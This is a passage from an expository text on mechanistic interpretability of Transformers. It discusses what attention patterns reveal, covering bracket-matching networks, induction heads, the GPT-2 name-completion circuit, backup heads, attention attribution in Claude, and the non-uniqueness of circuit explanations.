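This experiment supports using balance as a training aim more than as a diagnostic. The penalty acts on the outputs and directly trains the network to ignore matched brackets, which is most of what it must learn to process long strings. The improvement could therefore come from this direct training, with better-balanced attention as a side effect. When Wen and colleagues repeated the experiment on prefixes, in which some brackets may remain open, violations no longer predicted accuracy, although the penalty still helped.

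### How far the proofs reach

Perfect prediction at every length is a demanding standard, so Wen and colleagues also proved a version of the result for networks that are nearly perfect on strings of length N. In these networks, the remainder after a matched pair cancels is at most a constant divided by N, relative to the size of the outputs that distinguish one prediction from another, so longer strings require closer cancellation.

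But "nearly perfect" here means an average error so small that the network predicts well even after the rarest possible prefix. With two types of bracket, and opening and closing equally likely, the limit on the error is proportional to (1/16)^N. For a maximum depth of 4, the theorem first applies at N = 33, where the limit is below about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰. Ordinary training comes nowhere near this, so the theorem gives a reason to look for balance but can't guarantee it in a real network.

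The uniform solution also depends on the order of operations within a layer. Standard GPT-style layers add the head's output to the residual stream before normalizing. In the example above, "(" contributed 0.25 to the output because there were four tokens. With 1,000 tokens it would contribute 0.001, which is tiny compared with what is already in the stream. Wen and colleagues acknowledge their sufficiency result fails for this architecture, although they say similar balance conditions remain necessary. Networks with uniform attention still work well on shorter strings, and the ones Wen and colleagues trained reached more than 99% accuracy.

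Another of their theorems is about the weight matrices that a network learns. If a Transformer with random weights is four times as deep as a smaller target Transformer and somewhat wider, then with high probability it can be made to approximate any Transformer of the target's size by setting selected weights to zero. The extra layers can be made to just pass their input along, and they can be anywhere in the network. As a result, for any one matrix of the large network, there are two ways of setting weights to zero that leave that matrix identical but produce networks that behave differently, so the matrix alone is not enough to tell them apart.

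This proves that one matrix is never guaranteed to identify a network's function. How much a matrix or an attention pattern reveals in practice depends on which networks training tends to produce, which the theorem doesn't address. Training may very rarely produce two networks that share a matrix. The theorem also applies only to methods that examine a single component, which Wen and colleagues therefore call "myopic". They don't regard the theorem as an objection to working out how the parts of a particular model fit together, as Nanda and colleagues did for a small Transformer trained on modular addition.

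In modular addition, the type of attention provides some information about the computation, because constant attention cannot multiply the inputs together as ordinary attention can. For brackets, however, the uniform and stack-like heads can pass on exactly the same vector, so later layers need not differ. How much we can infer about the rest of the network from a pattern therefore depends on whether another pattern could have produced the same result. Even for modular addition, Zhong and colleagues identified the computations mainly from the outputs and token vectors rather than from a heatmap.

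### Grammars that need more than a stack

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied much harder languages. They invented grammars in which each symbol expands repeatedly into two or three others, producing strings of up to 729 tokens. Every token is a 1, 2 or 3, and many short stretches could have come from several symbols, so a reader can't work out the structure from left to right with a simple stack.

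The textbook solution is dynamic programming, which solves small problems, stores the answers and combines them. For a grammar, it records which symbols could have produced each short stretch of the string, then joins neighbouring stretches into longer ones. If symbol a expands into b and c, and b could have produced one stretch and c the next, then a could have produced the two together.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with the architecture of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, to continue such strings. At first sight, the attention weights depended mostly on how far apart two tokens were. The researchers therefore calculated the average weight for each distance and subtracted it:

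$$B_{j\to i}=A_{j\to i}-\bar A_{j-i}$$

where A is the weight that position j gives to position i, and Ā is the average over all pairs of positions the same distance apart. What remained was strongest between tokens that end a stretch, and in particular from the end of one stretch to the end of the nearest one before it. Dynamic programming needs just this connection, since joining two neighbouring stretches requires information about both.

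The attention patterns were informative here only after Allen-Zhu and Li used the grammar to find where stretches ended and averaged over many strings. A person looking at the heatmap for one string would mostly see the effect of distance. Even with their analysis, Allen-Zhu and Li claim only that the models do something like dynamic programming, because dynamic programming has exponentially many possible implementations.

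They also trained variants whose attention could not depend on the text. In one, the weights depended only on the distance between tokens, and in another, the heads took uniform averages over windows of different lengths. The table compares the models on the hardest grammar. The middle column shows how far each model's predictions were from the true probabilities. The last column shows the results of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the final layer's vectors. It gives how often the probe correctly identified which large-scale symbol, one level below the root of the grammar, a token belonged to.

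| Model | Divergence from true probabilities | Accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GPT-2 | 0.00455 | 85.9% |
| GPT-2 with relative positions | 0.00043 | 93.5% |
| Attention that depends only on distance | 0.00093 | 93.9% |
| Fixed uniform averages | 0.00112 | 93.5% |
| Untrained GPT-2 | – | 68.6% |

The model with uniform averages did better than standard GPT-2 in both columns. It could not attend to the ends of stretches, yet its vectors contained the structure of the string at least as clearly. A model therefore doesn't need to attend to those ends to learn such a grammar this well, just as it doesn't need stack-like attention for brackets. Attending to them may still help, since the model with relative positions, which can do so, had the lowest divergence.

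The results also do not establish that standard GPT-2 relies on this attention. Allen-Zhu and Li base their case on the patterns' resemblance to dynamic programming and on what the probes could recover. A probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. A more direct test of their account would block attention between the ends of neighbouring stretches and compare the result with blocking other connections of the same length and weight.

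### Extracting a whole program

Recent work tries to recover the algorithm from the whole network, with attention as only one part of the evidence. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translate small Transformers into a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a Transformer. One operation scores pairs of positions, another uses those scores to compute a weighted average, and a third transforms each position separately.

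The translation exactly reproduces the network's behaviour if its normalization steps can be replaced by linear ones, but the resulting program is enormous. For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string, it had 16,201,616 lines. Huang and colleagues then remove parts of the program, check whether the outputs change, and replace learned matrices with simple rules where they can. For that task, three lines were enough. They count an extraction as successful if the program matches the network's answers at every position that matters on at least 90% of inputs.

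Some of their networks were trained on brackets of a single type. For a maximum depth of 4, the extracted program has four lines. It averages uniformly over all the tokens so far to get the proportions of opening brackets, closing brackets and start tokens, then compares them. A closing bracket is allowed if there are more opening than closing brackets so far. Another opening bracket is allowed if the difference between their shares is less than four times the share of the start token. After "()(", for example, the shares are 0.5 for opening brackets, 0.25 for closing brackets and 0.25 for the start token. The difference is 0.25, which equals the start token's share, so the depth is 1 and the next bracket can be either opening or closing.

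Training thus produced a uniform solution that nobody had imposed, and the start token has the same role as in Wen and colleagues' first layer. Networks for maximum depths of 2 and 12 ran variants of the same algorithm, but their attention gave opening and closing brackets different weights. Suppose a head gives each closing bracket twice the weight of the other tokens. After "(", the shares are then 0.4 for opening brackets, 0.4 for closing brackets and 0.2 for the start token. Comparing the two bracket shares would wrongly suggest that every bracket is matched, but a later step that halves the closing brackets' share recovers the depth of 1. The two networks' heatmaps would differ, and only someone who knew the later step could see that both were counting.

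On other tasks, the attention patterns revealed more of the algorithm. In the extracted program for sorting numbers, each number attends most to the smallest number that is larger than it, the one that should come next. In a program for copying a string without repeated tokens, one operation attends to the position just before the current one, and another finds an earlier position whose preceding token matches the current token. These steps work by selecting a position, so the attention pattern shows which position they select, whereas counting brackets doesn't require selecting one.

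Extraction succeeded for all eight algorithmic tasks, and for 9 of the 14 formal languages, on which some network handled strings longer than those in training. It failed for the networks that could not handle longer strings. Huang and colleagues suggest that these networks have no short program to find, which is plausible, but the method may also have missed a simple algorithm. Extraction failed for brackets with a maximum depth of 3 because the network's normalization steps could not be made linear, even though the networks for depths 2 and 4 had simple programs.

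A successful extraction is much stronger evidence than a suggestive heatmap, because researchers have removed parts of the network and checked the effect. It isn't conclusive, since a program can disagree with the network on up to a tenth of inputs. Huang and colleagues also refit some parts to reproduce outputs, and two different algorithms can produce the same outputs. Their networks have at most four layers, and each learns one artificial task. Matching brackets of one type requires only a count, so these programs don't show how a trained network keeps track of several types. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model would reduce to a short program, but think parts of one might.

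## Attention patterns as evidence in circuit analysis

A whole language model probably won't reduce to a short program, so researchers usually study one behaviour at a time and look for a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that is responsible for that behaviour. Attention patterns often give the first clue to what a head contributes to a circuit. A causal claim requires more experiments, because an attention pattern doesn't show what information the head passes on or whether the output depends on that information.

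### Where a head looks and what it passes on

Let x_j be the vector in the residual stream at position j. Leaving normalization aside, a head adds the following to the stream at position i:

$$\text{output}_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,W_OW_V\,x_j,\qquad A_{ij}=\text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K\,x_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

W_Q and W_K form the query-key circuit, which determines the attention weights A. The value matrix W_V and the output matrix W_O form the output-value circuit, which determines what a position contributes per unit of attention weight. A heatmap shows only A, so two heads with identical heatmaps can have opposite effects.

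Elhage and colleagues found an error in Transformers whose only layer is an attention layer. A head can help to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its query-key circuit makes "in" and "at" attend to the earlier "keep", and its output-value circuit then raises the probability of "mind" and "bay". But the effect of attending to "keep" doesn't depend on which word is attending, so the head also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". A heatmap doesn't show this error, because it only shows "in" attending to "keep", which looks sensible.

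Elhage and colleagues examined the output-value matrices directly to learn what heads pass on. In a one-layer model, 10 of 12 heads appeared to be copying, meaning that attending to a token tended to raise that token's own probability. They also describe a way to study this half of a head in isolation, which is to record the attention patterns from one run and then run the model again with the patterns frozen at those values. In a model with only attention layers, each logit is then a linear function of the input tokens, so a researcher can calculate every token's contribution exactly. This calculation takes the patterns as given, so it doesn't explain what causes them.

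Elhage and colleagues consider attention patterns straightforward to interpret when heads act alone. The patterns become harder to interpret when an earlier head changes a later head's queries, keys or values. Changes to the queries or keys alter which positions the later head attends to, and changes to the values alter the information it passes on.

### Induction heads

Suppose that a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later contains "Aunt" again. An induction head attends from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" and raises the probability that "Sally" comes next. More generally, it completes A B … A with B. The usual mechanism needs two heads in different layers:

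1. A previous-token head attends from "Sally" to the first "Aunt" and records at "Sally" that the preceding token was "Aunt".
2. At the second "Aunt", the induction head's query looks for positions whose preceding token was "Aunt". The key at "Sally" now matches, so "Sally" gets a large weight.
3. The induction head's output-value circuit copies "Sally" to the position of the second "Aunt", which raises the logit of "Sally" as the next token.

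Elhage and colleagues use this case to show that an attention pattern can be both very informative and misleading. The link from "Aunt" to "Sally" often explains the prediction well. But the first "Aunt" determines where the induction head attends, even though that head gives it almost no weight. Someone who saw only the previous-token head's pattern would probably dismiss it as trivial because it just attends one step back. Gradients can also miss the influence of the first "Aunt", because when a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, small changes in the keys barely change its weights.

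The same pattern can come from a different algorithm. In GPT-2, Elhage, Olsson and others at the AI company Anthropic saw evidence that an earlier head attends from the second "Aunt" to the first and copies the first one's position. The induction head then attends to the position after that. Its heatmap still shows "Aunt" attending to "Sally", but the information about where to attend arrives through the query instead of the key. A researcher can use the pattern to narrow the mechanism down to these two, but would have to disrupt the queries and keys separately to find out which one the model uses.

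*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defined an induction head by two properties, one concerning where the head attends and the other what it outputs. The first is prefix matching, meaning that on a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token. The second is copying, meaning that the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to. Random tokens make this a hard test because a model can't rely on which words usually go together.

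A head can score high for prefix matching but low for copying. In a model with 13 billion parameters, a head that copied text literally scored 0.75 for prefix matching and 0.89 for copying. Another head, which attended from each word of a translation to the matching next word in the original, scored 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process the second head's output further.

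### Do models depend on induction heads?

Olsson and colleagues investigated whether induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was on the 500th token than on the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 in a short period of training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Induction heads appeared in the same period. One-layer models, which can't combine two heads in sequence, formed no induction heads and gained little in-context learning.

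This coincidence across many models is unlikely to be chance, but the two events could have a common cause. For example, the models might learn at that point how to combine layers in general, which would make both induction heads and other mechanisms possible. Olsson and colleagues also had only about 15 training snapshots for the large models, so events that happened at different times could appear simultaneous.

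They therefore changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. Each head could mix the key at a position with the key before it. If g is the current key's share, a number between 0 and 1 that training sets separately for each head, the mixed key at position j is

$$\text{mixed key}_j=g\,k_j+(1-g)\,k_{j-1}$$

This change makes a previous-token head unnecessary. With it, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than before. The result is good evidence that matching on the preceding token is enough to produce the improvement. It is weaker evidence about large models, where other mechanisms could also contribute.

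Ablation provided the most direct evidence. In small models with only attention layers, removing induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. In small models that also had MLPs, the layers usually placed between attention layers, Olsson and colleagues considered the ablations only suggestive evidence that induction heads caused most in-context learning, because interactions between MLPs and attention could also contribute. They ran no ablations on their full-scale models.

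Later work extended the intervention to somewhat larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports ablating every detected induction head in models that had to learn artificial token sequences from context. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while a model with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little or no effect, so general damage to the models can't explain the result. Either the 3-billion-parameter model had another way to predict part of the sequence, or the detection method missed some of its induction heads.

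Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, 2025) proved that training a simplified Transformer on a minimal task stays within 19 dimensions of its parameter space. In experiments, they found that only three of these dimensions account for the appearance of an induction head. The time until the head appears grows with the square of the context length. Their work explains how an induction head can form, though the full training of a language model involves many other tasks at once.

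### Completing a sentence with the right name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced a circuit from output back to input in the language model GPT-2 small. They gave it unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which should continue with "Mary". A simple rule for this task is to find the names, discard any that occurs twice and output the remaining one. They scored the model by subtracting the wrong name's logit from the right name's. The difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name in 99.3% of sentences.

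Their main tool was path patching. For each sentence, they made a counterpart with the same grammar but three unrelated names, which left no obvious answer. They then reran the model on the original sentence while replacing one head's output with its output on the counterpart, but only along a chosen path, such as the direct path from that head to the logits. If the score fell, the path had carried information the model used.

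Wang and colleagues began with the heads that affect the logits directly. Patching three of them lowered the score sharply. From the last word, "to", these heads attended mostly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59. This suggested that they copy whichever name they attend to. To test this, the researchers calculated what each head would write if it attended perfectly to a given name. The name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these heads name movers.

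Patching two other heads instead raised the score. These negative name movers also attend to names, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to. From the heatmaps alone, anyone would have mistaken them for name movers. Wang and colleagues speculate that they help the model hedge, which reduces its loss when it is wrong.

To explain the name movers' attention, Wang and colleagues next patched the paths from earlier heads into the name movers' queries and found four heads that mattered. These heads attend from the token "to" to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. When they patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". This shows that the four heads help cause the name movers' attention pattern, which nobody could have established from the pattern alone.

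Tracing back one more step led to heads active at the second "John". Some attend to the first "John", and others are induction heads, which attend to the word after it, "went". An induction head would normally promote "went" as the next word, but here the useful part of the output appears to be the location of the first "John". Patching in outputs from sentences with altered position information lowered the score at least 88% as much as patching the four later heads did. Outputs from sentences with a different name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect.

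The table separates the two halves of each type of head in the circuit.

| Heads | Where they look | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | "went" → first "John" | that "John" came before |
| Duplicate-token | second "John" → first "John" | position of the first "John" |
| Induction | second "John" → "went" | position of the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | "to" → second "John" | a signal to avoid "John" |
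| Name mover | "to" → "Mary" | "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | "to" → "Mary" | evidence against "Mary" |

The complete circuit has 26 heads, including the backup name movers, which the researchers found only after removing the ordinary name movers.

### Scores for a circuit

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by replacing the outputs of all heads outside it with averages from the counterpart sentences. They used averages rather than zeros because later layers may rely on a head's usual output, even when it carries no information about the sentence. They left the MLPs in place. With the other heads replaced, the model achieved 87% of its original score.

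That figure can hide missing parts. Suppose that a model has two identical mechanisms and produces the right answer if either works. A circuit with only one of them would match the model perfectly. Wang and colleagues therefore also asked whether the circuit C and the model M still match after losing the same set of heads K. With F for the average score, the mismatch is

$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

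The mismatch was small for random sets and for whole groups of heads, but a search for the worst sets found mismatches of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. The circuit therefore describes the intact model well but is a poor guide to how the model works after some kinds of damage. A smaller circuit, without the backup or negative name movers, had a mismatch with the intact model of only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so ranking the two by that number alone would favor the less complete explanation.

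Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to correctly predict errors on new sentences. If the model finds the answer by avoiding repeated names, repeating the correct answer, "Mary", should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred "John" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding another "John" instead reduced the error rate to 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone didn't cause the errors. They concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit. They also don't fully understand the attention of the S-inhibition heads or the role of the MLPs, and all their main test sentences came from 15 templates.

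### Heads that take over

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the score fell by only 5% because other heads took over. They selected the eight heads with the largest direct effect after the removal and called them backup name movers. Four of these had already behaved much like name movers before the removal, although they contributed less. An attention pattern can thus indicate a role that a head would take on if other heads were removed, as well as its current role.

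Ablation measures the contribution of the removed components minus whatever other components add in response. Suppose some heads contribute 2.0 to a score of 3.5, and later heads add 1.8 once those heads are removed. Ablation then lowers the score by only 0.2, which understates the original contribution by a factor of ten. Path patching to the logits avoids most of this problem because the other heads keep the outputs they had on the original sentence, so it could identify the name movers as important even though ablating them barely lowered the score.

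Both measurements are valid for different purposes. A developer who plans to delete heads needs to know the effect after other heads have compensated. Holding the other heads fixed is more relevant for someone explaining what produced a particular answer. Anyone making a causal claim has to specify which effect they mean.

Wang and colleagues suspected that compensation came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors backup components. But *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one attention layer, another compensated, even in language models trained without dropout. Dropout may still encourage backups, but they can form without it. The paper also found that late MLP layers tend to suppress the model's most likely next token. If ablation makes that token less likely, these layers may suppress it less, which would offset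 part of the drop without any backup head.

Olsson and colleagues point out that normalization can also hide a head's importance. Suppose two heads each add 1 in the direction of the right answer, and the rest of the stream has length 1 in an unrelated direction. After normalization to length 1, the part that favours the answer is 2/√5, or about 0.89. Removing one head halves the heads' contribution but reduces its normalized size by only 21%, to 1/√2, or about 0.71.

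Researchers can also scale a head's output instead of removing the head. Kadem and Zheng's survey describes a method from Basile and colleagues (2025) that labels heads by the words their outputs promote and then rescales those outputs. Reversing the sign of heads associated with colour made a vision-language model omit colours from its descriptions, while multiplying their outputs by five filled the descriptions with colour words. Suppressing 32 heads associated with toxic language reduced toxic outputs by 34% to 51%, far more than suppressing random heads did. These experiments support claims about what the heads output, but they don't test whether the heads' attention patterns matter, since the patterns could stay the same when the outputs are rescaled. The survey needs checking against the original papers, because it describes one of Wang and colleagues' name movers as a head that suppresses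 the right answer.

### Why a head attends where it does

Researchers at Anthropic had earlier developed attribution graphs, which trace a model's output back through features. A feature is a learned direction in the model's internal vectors that tends to be active for something recognizable, such as names of aunts and uncles. The researchers froze the attention patterns to keep the influence of one feature on another linear, as Elhage and colleagues had done in small models. The graphs therefore did not show why heads attended where they did. They also summed the contributions of all the heads, so they did not show which head carried the information.

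For some prompts, the omission removed most of the explanation. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph showed a strong link from the earlier "Sally" to the output, which explained only that the model answered "Sally" because it attended to "Sally".

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled this gap. If the vectors at the query and key positions are each approximately a sum of features, the attention score splits into one term for every pair of features:

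$$x_q^{\top}W_{QK}\,x_k=\sum_{i,j}a_i\,b_j\,(f_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,g_j)+\text{remaining terms}$$

The f_i are features at the query position, the g_j are features at the key position, a_i and b_j are their activations, and W_QK is W_Q^T W_K. The remaining terms cover constants and anything the features don't capture.

In one prompt, Claude had to complete a second mention of "Aunt Mary Sue" after "Aunt Mary". The table shows contributions to the attention score from the second "Mary" to "Sue". The values are invented, but arranged to resemble what Kamath and colleagues found.

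| Feature at the query | Key feature: token after "Mary" | Key feature: name of an aunt or uncle |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| Name of an aunt or uncle | 0.2 | 2.0 |

The total score is 5.3, nearly all of it from two separate matches. One continues a repeated name, and the other applies to relatives' names in general. Removing the "Mary" feature from the query would lower the score to 2.2. If the only other position had a score of 4.0, the weight on "Sue" would then fall from 0.79 to 0.14. The attention weight alone would not show that two different matches produced it.

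The method also calculates how much each head contributes to the link between two features. For head h, source feature s and target feature t, the contribution is

$$a_sa_t\,(v_t^{\top}O_hV_h\,v_s)\,A^h_{ts}$$

where the v's are the features' directions, the a's are their activations, O_h and V_h are the head's output and value matrices, and A is the attention weight. If what the head passes on has no component in the target feature's direction, the contribution is zero, however large the weight.

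Kamath and colleagues tested several of these explanations by intervention. In the first "Aunt Sally" prompt, they reduced the feature for relatives' names at "Sally", only where it entered the query-key circuits of selected heads. Claude then predicted generic aunts' names instead of repeating "Sally". In a multiple-choice question, they moved the feature for a correct answer from one option to another, which changed the option Claude chose.

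In the most surprising case, Claude was asked whether a banana is yellow. The researchers expected it to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. Instead, one set of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two fitted, and another set did so when they clashed. Replacing some of the "yellow" information in the heads' queries with "red" changed which heads attended and flipped Claude's answer from "Yes" to "No". Both sets could attend to the same word, so a heatmap averaged over them might look much the same for a true statement and a false one.

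These interventions come closer than earlier attribution graphs to explaining why an attention pattern arises, but they cover only a few chosen prompts. The method explains attention scores, but the weights also depend on the scores at competing positions, and researchers still have to look for important competitors by hand. Some causes also lie in the parts that the features don't capture. Compensation between heads was another obstacle. In the "Aunt Sally" experiment, Kamath and colleagues had to alter roughly 3% to 10% of all heads, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the others. They suspect that when one head stops attending, a later one starts.

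### Would sparser models be easier to explain?

Redundancy makes circuits hard to isolate. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at the same time, and typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour. One response is to encourage sparsity during training, so there are fewer parts to trace. Kamath and colleagues mention earlier work that trained features so that only a few pairs would contribute to each attention score, which simplifies the description of a model without changing the model itself.

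Training the model with sparse attention or sparse weights is a more radical step. If an attention weight is exactly zero, the head moves nothing directly between those two positions, whereas a small softmax weight can still let some information through. If most of the learned weights are also zero, there are fewer ways for another component to do the same job. The remaining attention may still not be causally important, because a head can attend to a position that contributes nothing useful. Researchers would also have to check that a circuit found in a sparse model exists in the ordinary model they want to understand, because the ordinary model may have learned the same behaviour differently.

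### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even a circuit that passes causal tests may not be the only one to do so. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough for them to check every candidate circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to do this with simpler logical operations:

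| Inputs a, b | a OR b | NOT (a AND b) | a AND NOT b | b AND NOT a | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One algorithm computes the second and third columns and outputs 1 if both are 1. Another computes the fourth and fifth columns and outputs 1 if either is 1. To test whether a network implements an algorithm, researchers assign each of the algorithm's intermediate values to some of the network's neurons. In both the algorithm and the network, they then replace an intermediate value with the one produced by another input, and check whether the two outputs still agree. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which they agree.

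Méloux and colleagues found that more than one algorithm could get a perfect score of 1 on the same trained network, and that one algorithm could do so in several places in the network. When they instead searched first for parts of the network that reproduced its outputs, they found many that did so without error, and the same part often had several valid interpretations.

Some of these alternative explanations may be compatible. A network can contain two mechanisms for the same task, as GPT-2's backup heads suggest. An explanation of each could be true of the neurons it describes, but neither would be complete. Removing one mechanism and checking what remains, as Wang and colleagues did, can expose the other. Having two mechanisms doesn't explain cases where several interpretations fit the same set of neurons equally well.

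Méloux and colleagues consider giving up the demand for a unique explanation. Someone who only wants to predict or control a model may be satisfied with any explanation that lets them do so reliably. If the aim is to identify the algorithm, they suggest stricter criteria or several complementary tests. In causal scrubbing, a demanding test described in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers swap in activations from other inputs that should be equivalent if their explanation is right, then check whether the model's behaviour stays the same. Wang and colleagues use similar logic when they put different names in the same positions to test their claim about what the heads ignore. Further tests can eliminate rival explanations, but they can't guarantee that only one will remain. It is also unclear how far Méloux and colleagues' results apply to large Transformers, because they come from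 tiny networks without attention.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) raises a more general problem. An algorithm's intermediate values may be spread over many neurons, so researchers often learn a map between the network's internal vectors and those values. The paper proves that if this map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm that gives the same outputs. One assumption is that different inputs produce different internal states. A powerful enough map can then identify the input from the internal state and compute the algorithm's intermediate values itself.

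They showed this on Wang and colleagues' name task. With non-linear maps, untrained language models with random parameters reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, though they can't do the task. The perfect score was therefore no evidence that the models had learned the algorithm. Running the same analysis on an untrained model is a simple control, and an explanation that scores equally well there should not count as a finding about what a model learned in training.

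Restricting the maps to linear ones avoids the proof, but researchers then have to assume that models store the relevant information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) partly supports this assumption by noting that nobody has found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. However, researchers have found one in small recurrent networks, and those who search only with linear maps would be unlikely to find one in a language model. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some information is stored non-linearly. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers should disclose the assumptions their causal claims depend on, which would at least let readers judge whether linearity is reasonable in a given case.

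Claims about attention heads depend on such maps to different extents. Wang and colleagues' evidence that the name movers affect the answer comes from replacing the heads' actual outputs along specified paths. This evidence does not rely on a learned translation, so Sutter and colleagues' proof does not undermine it. The claim that the S-inhibition heads "remove duplicate names" requires more interpretation, because another description of the signal might predict the same effects on these sentences. Kamath and colleagues' explanations also depend on the features they learned, and a different set of features could divide the same attention score into different pairs.
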